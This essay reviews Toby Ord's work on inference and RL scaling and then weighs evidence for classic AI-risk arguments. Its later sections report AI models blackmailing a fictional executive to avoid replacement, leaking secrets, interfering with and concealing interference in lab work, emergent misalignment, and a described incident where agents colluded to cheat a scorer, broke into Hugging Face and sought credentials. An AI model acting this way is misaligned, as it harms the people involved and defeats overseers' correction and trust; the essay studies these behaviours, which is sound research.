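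Regulators cannot easily fix this by adding inference to the total, because the total would then depend on how people use a model. The thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, but the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Inference scaling also has a technical limit, since many ways of using more inference stop helping after a while. Ord expected developers to raise that limit quickly, and pointed out that o3 could already make use of 10,000 times as much computation as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model.

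In February 2025, Ord wrote that inference scaling threatened to break regulation based on training-compute thresholds. That October, he wrote in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) only that it would "complicate" matters, and that governments need not abandon the thresholds. Models with the most training can use extra inference too, so they will probably remain the most capable. He now wanted regulators to test what a model can do when it has plenty of inference, which the EU's code of practice already asks developers to take into account. His later view is more convincing, because a threshold that misses some dangerous models can still be an easy way to find most of them.

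Ord also softened his claims about theft. If training stops growing while the inference for each answer grows a hundredfold, a thief who steals a model avoids the cost of training it but still has to pay much more to run it. Stolen models and openly released ones are then worth less to anyone who wants to offer a service to millions. In October he added an exception, which matters more than the general point for catastrophic risk. Someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon needs only a few good answers, and more inference could get those answers from a weaker model.

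Governments would also find it harder to see what companies are doing. A large training run works best in a single huge data centre, but companies can spread inference over many smaller ones. Bostrom's proposed inspectors, who would check that the biggest data centres were idle, might therefore miss much of the inference.

### Training the gains back into the model

All these effects depend on companies using the extra inference to serve customers. They could instead use it in-house to build the next model. In the simplest version, a model thinks for a long time about many problems, and the company keeps the best proofs, programs and essays as training text for its successor. This might make up for the shortage of good human writing.

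Ord was more interested in repeating the process many times. He describes how DeepMind did so in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, a later program for playing Go. Each round had two steps:

1. The network played 25,000 games against itself, searching through thousands of possible continuations before each move. With the search, it played much better than it did on instinct alone.
2. DeepMind trained the network to choose, without searching, the moves it had found by searching.

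The improved network then made the next search stronger. Within three days the system won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds, it had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Even without searching, it played at 3,055, about the level of a professional.

If this worked for language models, a company would pay for the long reasoning once, during training, and customers would get the benefit cheaply. The $10,000 worker might become a $1 worker after all. Ord calls this a form of recursive self-improvement, so it is one way claim 4, the intelligence explosion, could come true. This self-improvement might also happen in secret, since the EU's rules require oversight only when a company puts a model on the market. Ord wanted companies to be required to disclose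 what their best systems can do and what they plan next. He also thought there might be a better case for regulating companies instead of individual models, an idea he took from a paper co-written by Dean Ball, who debated Tegmark later that year.

Go suits this method unusually well because every game ends with a clear winner. Ord listed ways it could fail for language models, and in October he added that no laboratory appeared to have made it work, which "should give pause". Companies do carry out the second step by training small, cheap models to imitate the written reasoning of large ones, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes. This makes existing abilities cheaper, but it does not show that repeating the cycle would keep producing new ones.

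### A half-life for AI agents

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, from May 2025, Ord turned to how reliable agents are. The research organisation METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and finds the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time. That length had been doubling every seven months. Ord suggested a simple explanation, that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. If *T* is the length an agent completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

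*p* = (1/2)^(*t*/*T*)

Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. One would expect this if a long task is a chain of steps and the agent cannot recover from a mistake in any of them.

For an 80 percent chance of success, *t*/*T* must be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 59-minute tasks half the time, so the formula predicts an 80 percent success rate on 19-minute tasks. METR's figure was 15 minutes, which is reasonably close.

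The formula does much worse for Claude Opus 4.5. METR estimated that it completed tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes half the time. By the formula, it should have completed 93-minute tasks 80 percent of the time, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. For an employer who needs that reliability, the useful figure is therefore less than a tenth of the headline one. If both lengths double every seven months, the 80 percent length is about two years behind the 50 percent length, instead of the one year Ord had predicted.

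In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had convinced him that agents become less likely to fail the further they get. Hamilton's formula has one more number, *k*:

*p* = (1/2)^((*t*/*T*)^*k*)

This is Ord's original formula if *k* is 1, but if *k* is less than 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model and mostly close to 0.6. The table applies both formulas to Claude Opus 4.5.

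| Success rate | Constant risk (*k* = 1) | Falling risk (*k* = 0.6) | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 44 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 13 minutes | |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 15 seconds | |

Hamilton's correction accounts for most of the gap at 80 percent. A *k* of about 0.48 would fit METR's two figures exactly. Ord had expected an unusually low *k* for this model and was "pretty puzzled" when Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other models. He suspects that the data for any single model are too noisy. The result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet supports that suspicion. A *k* of 0.6 predicts 9 minutes, which is slightly further from METR's figure of 15 than Ord's original prediction of 19.

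It is even harder to estimate how long a task AI can complete with very high reliability. Hamilton also compared his curve with the one METR uses. The two fit the data about equally well, but at 99 percent reliability METR's curve gives a task length 20 times as long as his. Much useful work needs that level of reliability, so the uncertainty matters in practice.

People have a *k* of about 0.37, so their success rate falls more slowly than agents' does as tasks get longer. If a task is eight times as long as one they complete half the time, the formula predicts a 22 percent success rate for people and 9 percent for agents. Ord had already noticed the difference in 2025. People completed 90-minute tasks about half the time and still completed more than 20 percent of 12-hour tasks. He wrote that if the risk were constant, the rate at 12 hours would be 6.25 percent, but his own squaring rule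 gives 0.4 percent, so people exceeded the constant-risk prediction by much more than he said. One possible reason is that people notice and repair their mistakes. Another is that METR's human figures combine people of different ability, and the strongest of them would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

### One bit at a time

Two of Ord's essays from autumn 2025 explain why he doubts that reinforcement learning can replace the earlier scaling of pretraining. In pretraining, a model gets a correction after every token. In reinforcement learning on a checkable problem, it may write many thousands of tokens before learning only whether its final answer was right. That result provides at most one bit of information, and an average of about 0.08 bits if the model succeeds only 1 percent of the time. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance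 Initiative, 2025) estimates that reinforcement learning provides between 1,000 and a million times less information per hour of training than pretraining.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published charts to compare the gains from inference and reinforcement learning. Using 100 times as much compute for inference raised o1's AIME score from about 20 to 80 percent, but using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, raising the score from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

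This was still good value while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the budget. Increasing it from 1 percent to 10 percent of the cost of pretraining adds only about 9 percent to the total. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. Ord thought xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that its rivals were not far behind. A jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning, which he considered infeasible. That leaves inference scaling, which in his view gives a model more time to think without making it more intelligent.

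Epoch AI replied that the 10,000-fold figure rests on very little evidence. OpenAI had removed the numbers from one axis of the o1 charts, and Ord was reading slopes from a few points. In another study, a better training method more than doubled the slope, though at a much smaller scale. Epoch AI agreed with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to make good use of longer answers.

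### What an hour of work costs

METR's headline figures show what AI agents can do regardless of cost. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, from December 2025, Ord asked how much agents cost per hour of human work they replace. He used a METR chart that puts the cost of a human software engineer at about $120 an hour.

At their most economical task length, the agents were far cheaper than that, from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3. The hourly cost rose steeply on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour ones, and o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, the limit of its range. Since o3 fails half of the tasks at that length, someone who retries until it succeeds pays about $700 for each hour of finished work. Ord compared such results to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible rather than practical.

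Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. The evidence seems weaker than that, because the chart covers only a few models, METR had estimated some of OpenAI's prices, and Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower.

The forum post *Agent economics* combined these costs with Ord's half-life formula and found that the price of a successful result grows exponentially with the length of the task, while a human's wages grow in proportion to it. If the risk of failure is constant, an agent that completes a task half the time needs about 1,000 attempts to complete one ten times as long. With Hamilton's *k* of 0.6, it needs about 16. Ord has withdrawn the assumption of a constant rate, which weakens the post's conclusion that cheaper computation can hardly help.

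### Falling prices

Epoch AI's main objection is that high prices do not last. Ord compared models that were the best available when released, but the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls by a factor of about five to ten each year. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to get 27 percent right, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. If costs fell tenfold a year, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

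Other evidence also shows prices falling quickly. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which found that the price of a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens in about two years. In *The plunging price of thought*, a later report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compare this to a $50,000 car that costs $296 two years later. However, these tests cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, and an agent's work on a long project may not get cheaper as quickly. Epoch AI also warns that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on tests than in other work.

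The high price of the $10,000 worker would protect human jobs until it fell to that of a $120 engineer, which would take about 33 months if the cost falls fivefold a year and about 21 months if it falls 13-fold. Inference scaling would then give governments a useful two or three years to study human-level AI before it spread, but would not stop it from spreading.

Total spending can rise even as the price of a given ability falls, because customers want the newest abilities. IT-Online's *AI inference costs set to soar* (2026) reports a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that the inference cost of a typical AI agent job will rise more than fivefold through 2028, even as tokens get cheaper. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that teams of agents do better than single agents but cost substantially more. A team that used the strongest model only where it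 mattered did almost as well as one that used it throughout, and cost 70 percent less. The paper also warns that agents may develop ways of communicating that people find hard to audit, which would undo some of the benefit of readable reasoning.

Ord has followed the shift toward teams of AI agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites his September 2026 essay "Swarm scaling". In a forum comment, Ord considered whether many agents might do better than one agent that thinks for longer. Once a single agent's reasoning exceeds about a million tokens, it has to continue from a compressed summary of its own notes, and Ord guessed that extra thinking then helps less. But agents in a team also have to read compressed summaries of one another's work, so he was unsure which approach would work better.

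### Is more inference worth the money?

Some critics reply that the value of AI is rising as fast as its cost. In the discussion thread, Ben West cited OpenAI figures showing the company's computing power and revenue both tripling each year. Ord thought the match was too perfect to show that more computing power caused the higher revenue. He thought it more likely that higher revenue lets the company buy more computing power.

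*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a LessWrong post, raises a better objection. A single $100,000 query might solve a research problem that a $100 query could not. Mathematicians need to find a proof only once, and then everybody can use it, so the cost of finding it is more like the cost of training a model than the cost of serving customers. Ord's argument is strongest for routine work that somebody has to pay for every day.

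Ord's forecast follows from the costs. In the February 2026 thread, he estimated that growing computation would contribute about half as much to AI progress as it had since 2020. He expected at most a slight slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". His 2026 forecast looks doubtful, given the acceleration that Wiblin described later that year. But Ord had also said that METR's task lengths might keep rising because companies were spending more on inference, and a test that ignores cost would not reflect that extra spending.

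Nobody can judge the second part yet. Ord allowed for two more tenfold increases in reinforcement learning, and he does not rule out a new method replacing the present ones when they run out, much as successive inventions kept computer chips improving for decades. Continued fast progress at the end of 2027 would show that he underestimated how far the methods of 2025 could be replaced only if it came from such a method, and not from companies spending more on the old ones.

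## Whether language models support or weaken the books' argument about goal-seeking agents

Bostrom, Russell, Tegmark and Ord all argued that a powerful AI could be dangerous even if nobody intended harm. Their books differ in detail but share an argument with four steps:

1. Advanced AI will be an agent.
2. Its goals will differ from ours.
3. Whatever its goals are, power will usually help it achieve them.
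4. It will therefore resist people who try to correct it or switch it off.

*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists similar steps and adds that the AI will hide its real values during training, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

Pretraining weakened the first half of the argument because it produced systems that imitated people and pursued no particular goal. Reinforcement learning and the move to agents have since partly restored it. The second half is about what agents do, so researchers had little to test it on until companies built agents from language models.

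### From librarian to agent

Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* looked back at Bostrom's book in 2024, when most people knew AI as a chatbot. In Bostrom's terms, ChatGPT was an "oracle", which answers questions, and the custom versions OpenAI released in November 2023 were "genies", which can also carry out commands. The article called ChatGPT a "zombie librarian", extremely useful but no threat to humanity. It argued that programmers can call part of a program its "goal", but that nothing in the code corresponds to desire, so Bostrom was treating a machine as if it were a person.

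Bostrom's argument doesn't require an AI to have desires. A chess program defends its king without wanting anything, and its opponent still has to respond to its moves. The Quillette article concedes that a machine without feelings could in theory wipe out humanity by relentlessly optimising for something else, but doubts that such a machine could make real discoveries, arguing that discovery depends on feeling. The OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture two years later is evidence against that claim, unless the model has feelings.

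The article also misreads claim 1, orthogonality, by taking "orthogonal" to mean that a superintelligence's goals conflict with ours. Bostrom meant that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a superintelligence could share all our goals.

By July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once on a single set of tests, and many worked for days. They chose their own intermediate steps and assigned one another tasks. The first step of the argument has therefore come true, but only because companies deliberately turned text predictors into agents.

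These agents still differ from the one in the books. Bostrom's third category, the "sovereign", has an open-ended mandate to pursue its goals in the world. An agent in 2026 usually works on a task someone gave it and stops when the task is done or the computing budget runs out, so it has less reason to make long-term plans than a machine whose goal never expires.

### Understanding what people mean

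The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4 had gone a long way towards solving the problem of specifying human values in a form a computer could use, which earlier writers had thought extremely hard. When asked whether people would find a plan acceptable, GPT-4 usually answers about as well as an ordinary person. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared whether the plan was acceptable.

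Defenders of *Superintelligence* can reply that Bostrom expected machines to understand us. In the chapter on whether doom is the default outcome, he accepts that an AI told to make people happy may know we didn't want it to tamper with our brains. But he argues that its goal would be what its programmers wrote, so it would care what they meant only if that was useful, for example to help it pretend to share their aims.

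A model that understands people is not necessarily safe. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, blackmailed a fictional executive in 79 percent of runs of one test. Anthropic later used the same model to write thoughtful advice for people facing ethical dilemmas, so it could evidently recognize good conduct.

The reply works less well against Barnett, because Bostrom also assumed that by the time an AI understood human values, it might be clever enough to resist adopting them. He argued that developers therefore could not wait for that understanding and would have to give the AI the right values earlier, when it might be too simple to grasp an idea like happiness. Language models instead understood ordinary human intentions years before they could plan well enough to resist anyone, so developers can use that understanding while still shaping the model.

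In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had Claude draft advice for users with ethical dilemmas, then rewrite each answer to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the rewritten answers. Its average rate of misbehavior across three tests, of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell from 22 percent of runs to about 1 percent. Without the rewriting step, it fell only to 19 percent. The researchers used a document in ordinary English, interpreted by the model itself, to achieve much of what in 2014 seemed to require a formal definition of human values.

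The lower score shows that Claude behaves better in the tests, but not that it now cares about those values. Bostrom would expect the same improvement from a model that had learned to pretend. But long-standing deception is an unlikely explanation here, because Claude Sonnet 4 was far weaker than a superintelligence and openly failed these tests before the extra training.

### Counting possible goals

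Claim 1 is only about which goals are possible. Showing that a dangerous goal is *likely* takes a further argument, which some people have tried to supply by counting goals. They argue that almost any goal could lead an AI to scheme against its makers and only a few would make it harmless, so training should usually produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this reasoning, which they found in a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. They point out that a similar argument would prove that neural networks cannot learn. Suppose a network has to sort 1,100 pictures into cats and dogs, and its developers give it the answers for 1,000. There are 2^100 ways to label the other 100, and only one is completely right. If training picked at random among all the rules that fit the first 1,000 pictures, the chance of getting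 the rest right would be about 1 in 10^30, and the network would do no better than a coin toss on each new picture. Real networks do far better, because training strongly favours some rules over others. We can therefore infer very little from the number of possible goals about which goal a network will end up with.

The objection defeats any version of the argument that treats every possible goal as equally likely. But there are other reasons to expect scheming. Job applicants and politicians misrepresent their motives because it helps them get selected, and training also selects for whatever looks good to the people or programs grading the model. The comparison with ordinary learning is also slightly too optimistic, because networks often did memorise their examples until researchers worked out how to prevent it, and nobody has had as much practice at preventing scheming.

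*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a broader objection to the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours. It objects that they support this claim with an analogy to evolution instead of a theory that data could refute. It is reasonable to ask for such a theory. Since 2025, researchers have been able to see what kinds of goals training produces in practice.

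### Bad code and bad character

In one of the best-known experiments, run in early 2025, Betley and colleagues took well-behaved language models and trained them further on examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later paper that builds on the experiment, they also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions. Betley and colleagues called this effect "emergent misalignment". It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model that anyone can download.

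Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material, so the flaws cannot be the whole cause. A likely explanation is that the models learned something about the kind of person who would write such code. Someone who slips a security flaw into a customer's program, unlike a teacher who shows one to a class, is a saboteur, and saboteurs in human writing tend to behave badly in other ways.

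If so, developers can train a model to do one narrow thing and accidentally change its whole character. That supports the second step of the books' argument, that an AI's goals will differ from the ones its makers intended. But the new character is a familiar human villain, unlike a machine whose goal is to count grains of sand. Even if claim 1 holds in principle, a model that has learned from human writing seems far more likely to end up with some goals than others.

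Good behaviour can spread in the same way. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on advice conversations in which the dilemma was always somebody else's, but the training also improved Claude's conduct when it was the agent making the choice.

The insecure-code experiment is limited because the researchers deliberately chose harmful examples, which a careful developer would try to avoid. Giving a vicious answer to a question is also very different from making a plan, and the experiment did not show a model seeking power or protecting a goal over time.

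### Blackmail at a fictional company

Later in 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* tested 16 models from several companies in a scenario where they had to act. Each model played "Alex", an AI that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. Alex learns from the emails that an executive plans to replace it that afternoon and is having an affair. Nobody tells Alex to blackmail him, but the emails suggest that nothing else will prevent the replacement.

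Anthropic varied whether Alex's goals conflicted with the company's and whether Alex faced replacement. In the versions with a goal conflict, Alex had been told to serve American interests and the company was changing direction. For six of the models, the table gives the share of 100 runs in which the model resorted to blackmail.

| Model | Goal conflict and replacement | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
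| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |

When there was neither a conflict nor a threat, no model blackmailed anyone.

The last column is a useful test of claim 2, instrumental convergence. In that version, Alex had no assigned goal, and the emails said that its replacement would have exactly the same priorities and perform better. An agent that wants to survive only to get its job done would have no reason to object to being replaced. GPT-4.1 behaved like such an agent, since it often used blackmail when its goal was at stake and never when it wasn't. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate hardly changed between the two cases.

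Anthropic found several kinds of reasoning behind the blackmail in these runs. Sometimes the model's reasoning included doubts that the new system had the same priorities, a reason Bostrom's agent might also have. At other times it went straight to statements such as "Self-preservation is critical", which seems to fit Bengio's suggestion that models have copied the human wish to live better.

In a different test, Alex could leak secret blueprints to a rival that shared its goal. The emails included a guarantee that Alex would not be replaced, so it could not be acting to save itself. All 16 models leaked the blueprints, at rates from 4 to 100 percent. Anthropic then gave Claude Opus 4 eight goals in turn, in four opposing pairs, and every goal led to some leaks. This is roughly what we would expect if claim 2 is true. But the goal greatly affected the rate, which was 84 percent when Claude's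 goal was individual autonomy and 2 percent when it was to put ethical principles first.

The same result also supports the critics' view. Claude Opus 4 pursued whichever goal it found in its instructions, including opposite ones, and rewriting a few lines of text was enough to change that goal. The test therefore gives no sign of a single fixed goal that the model brought to every task, unlike the AI in *Superintelligence*, which protects its final goal from change.

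Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether the situation was real or a test. Out of 500 runs, it answered "real" in 21 percent and "test" in 65 percent, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs it called real and 6.5 percent of those it called a test. If a model behaves better because it thinks it is being tested, it has one of the abilities that a treacherous turn requires. But the written verdict may not have determined how the model acted. Getting caught up in the scenario's drama might have led it both to answer "real" and to blackmail the executive, without either causing the other.

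All these percentages come from situations that Anthropic designed to elicit bad behavior. It repeatedly adjusted the emails to make two of its own models misbehave, and it removed the honest options. It also placed the affair and the shutdown so close together that a model might assume it was supposed to connect them. At the time, Anthropic knew of no real case in which a model had behaved like this.

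### A story about an AI

A year later, Kutasov and colleagues explained why Claude had resorted to blackmail. Anthropic's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so it had not taught Claude how to behave as an agent with access to email. Claude therefore treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. It had presumably learned this behavior from science fiction, where AI often turns on its makers.

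They had two good pieces of evidence. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training applied to only one of the characters the model could play. They also trained a model on invented stories about AI behaving well, none written to address blackmail, and it behaved better. With a larger set of stories and documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

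This explanation is close to Russell's account of goals acquired by imitation, except that the model imitates fictional machines as well as people. It is also awkward for the four books, because a model that learns how AI behaves from human writing may learn it partly from warnings about AI. The behaviour is still harmful, since if a company gives a model real email access, the executive will receive the same threat whether the model is defending a goal or playing a part. But a part is easier to change, and a few million words of better examples reduced the behaviour considerably.

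The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on the blackmail test. Part of this success came from training on situations very similar to the test, which Anthropic did for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 but for no other models it released. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did.

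Newer models have also failed in new situations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put twelve of them in a fictional AI laboratory whose staff had decided, over the tested model's objections, to train away another model's ability to report on itself. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work in 19 of 20 runs and concealed its interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference once, and the other ten models never did in a combined 200 runs. Most of those ten quite often blocked or changed the work without permission, but they told the staff.

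Here, too, the researchers had searched for a situation that would produce failures, and 20 runs per model are too few to rank the models. A model that never concealed anything in 20 runs might still conceal something up to about one time in seven. The models overruled the people in charge, apparently out of concern for another model's welfare, a motive many people would understand. A machine can therefore share a good deal of human morality and still resist correction.

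### What the OpenAI agents were after

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is more valuable evidence than any of these tests because no researcher set it up to see what AI would do. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the attack for METR and the research group Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Over six days at OpenAI's offices, they used AI to analyse more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had shared, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote in their chains of thought.

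OpenAI had given the agents a test of hacking skill. The test's creators estimated that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks were impossible to do in the permitted way. Agents that were supposed to be working alone found a way to communicate, and about 1,200 of them began helping one another cheat. They soon discovered how to produce the right answers, but believed that an automated scorer would check their methods and fail them. About 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not checking their methods, so they could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

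The investigators had an AI classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
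| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main reason was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or earlier attempts.

The simplest explanation is that the agents were seeking reward. Reinforcement learning had strengthened whatever earned a passing score, and they went to extraordinary lengths to get one. One piece of evidence is that many agents were interested in falsifying the record of their actions but didn't seem interested in disguising their chains of thought, where they discussed the cheating openly. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, so the agents never learned to hide their reasoning from a scorer. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and they rarely wrote about deceiving people.

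Claim 2 also fits the incident, because it concerns means, whatever the final goal. The agents had dozens of different tasks, but most ended up pursuing the same things: information, credentials and access to more computers. Two-thirds of the sample sought infrastructure or credentials that might be generally useful. This behavior is much closer to what Bostrom described in 2012 than anything the chatbots of 2022 did.

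Some of the agents' behavior seems not to fit the books' argument about self-preservation. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, or end their own runs, so that others could learn about the scorer. One agent asked to do this reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent that cared only about its own score would gain nothing from this. But suppose it valued a pass by any of the agents, its own chance of passing was 2 percent, and the experiment would raise the chances of 500 others by a tenth of a percentage point each. By volunteering, it would give up 0.02 expected passes and gain 0.5. Bostrom had allowed for such cases in his 2012 article, where he pointed out that easily copied software may have little reason to preserve any particular copy.

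Seeking reward does not explain why the agents acted as if the others' scores mattered. They called one another "peers", expressed great excitement at finding company and pressed any that wavered to keep their promises. Russell's imitation account best explains this behaviour, since human writing contains many examples of loyal teams. A more mundane possibility is that the agents took requests from other agents as instructions. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that they had been trained to collaborate in some situations.

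These explanations can all be partly right. Reinforcement learning probably gave the agents their aim, they sought information and access because these were useful for achieving it, and imitation or training in teamwork shaped how they treated one another. Ord's version of the argument in *The Precipice*, which starts from an agent trained by reward, comes closest to describing the incident. But unlike his agent, which resists being switched off, some of these agents agreed to end their own runs.

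The agents understood that the attack was wrong, or at least outside their task. Many wrote that it was out of scope, but only a few held back from particular actions for ethical reasons, and only one refused to take part at all. In all the records, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are uncertain. They did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did the classifying, was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, which one would most need to know to choose between reward-seeking and imitation as explanations.

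### Which steps have held up

The claim that advanced AI will be an agent is much better supported than it was in 2022, when nobody had built agents from language models. The leading companies now sell them. Governments or companies could still decide to build less capable agents, as Ord hoped, but they would be giving up products that already exist.

The claim that power is useful for most goals is also better supported. In 2022 it rested almost entirely on reasoning about imaginary agents. Since then, real agents with many different tasks have broken into other people's computers to get the same few things. But the results of giving Claude Opus 4 eight different goals suggest that a goal that includes respect for ethical principles can nearly remove the temptation to seek power. Some of the exceptions Bostrom allowed for may be goals that developers can choose.

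Language models have made it less likely that an AI's goals will be alien to us, or that developers must define human values from scratch before a machine can understand them, because the models learn human aims and ideas of right and wrong by imitating human writing. But developers still get goals they did not ask for. Some come from stories in the training data, and others from scoring systems that reward passing a test by any means. Russell warned about the second kind in *Human Compatible*, and it may become more common as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training.

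Nobody can yet say whether advanced AI will resist correction. Models have done so in scenarios set in fictional companies, but further training greatly reduced the behaviour, and a model's goal often changed with its instructions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face evaded automated security checks but made little effort to deceive the people in charge, perhaps because those people were not preventing them from getting a passing score. To predict whether advanced AI will resist correction, researchers would need to know whether an agent can keep a goal of its own from one job to the next, and whether it would protect that goal from developers who tried to train it away. In tests, a model that protected its goal well would look the same as one that had no such goal.
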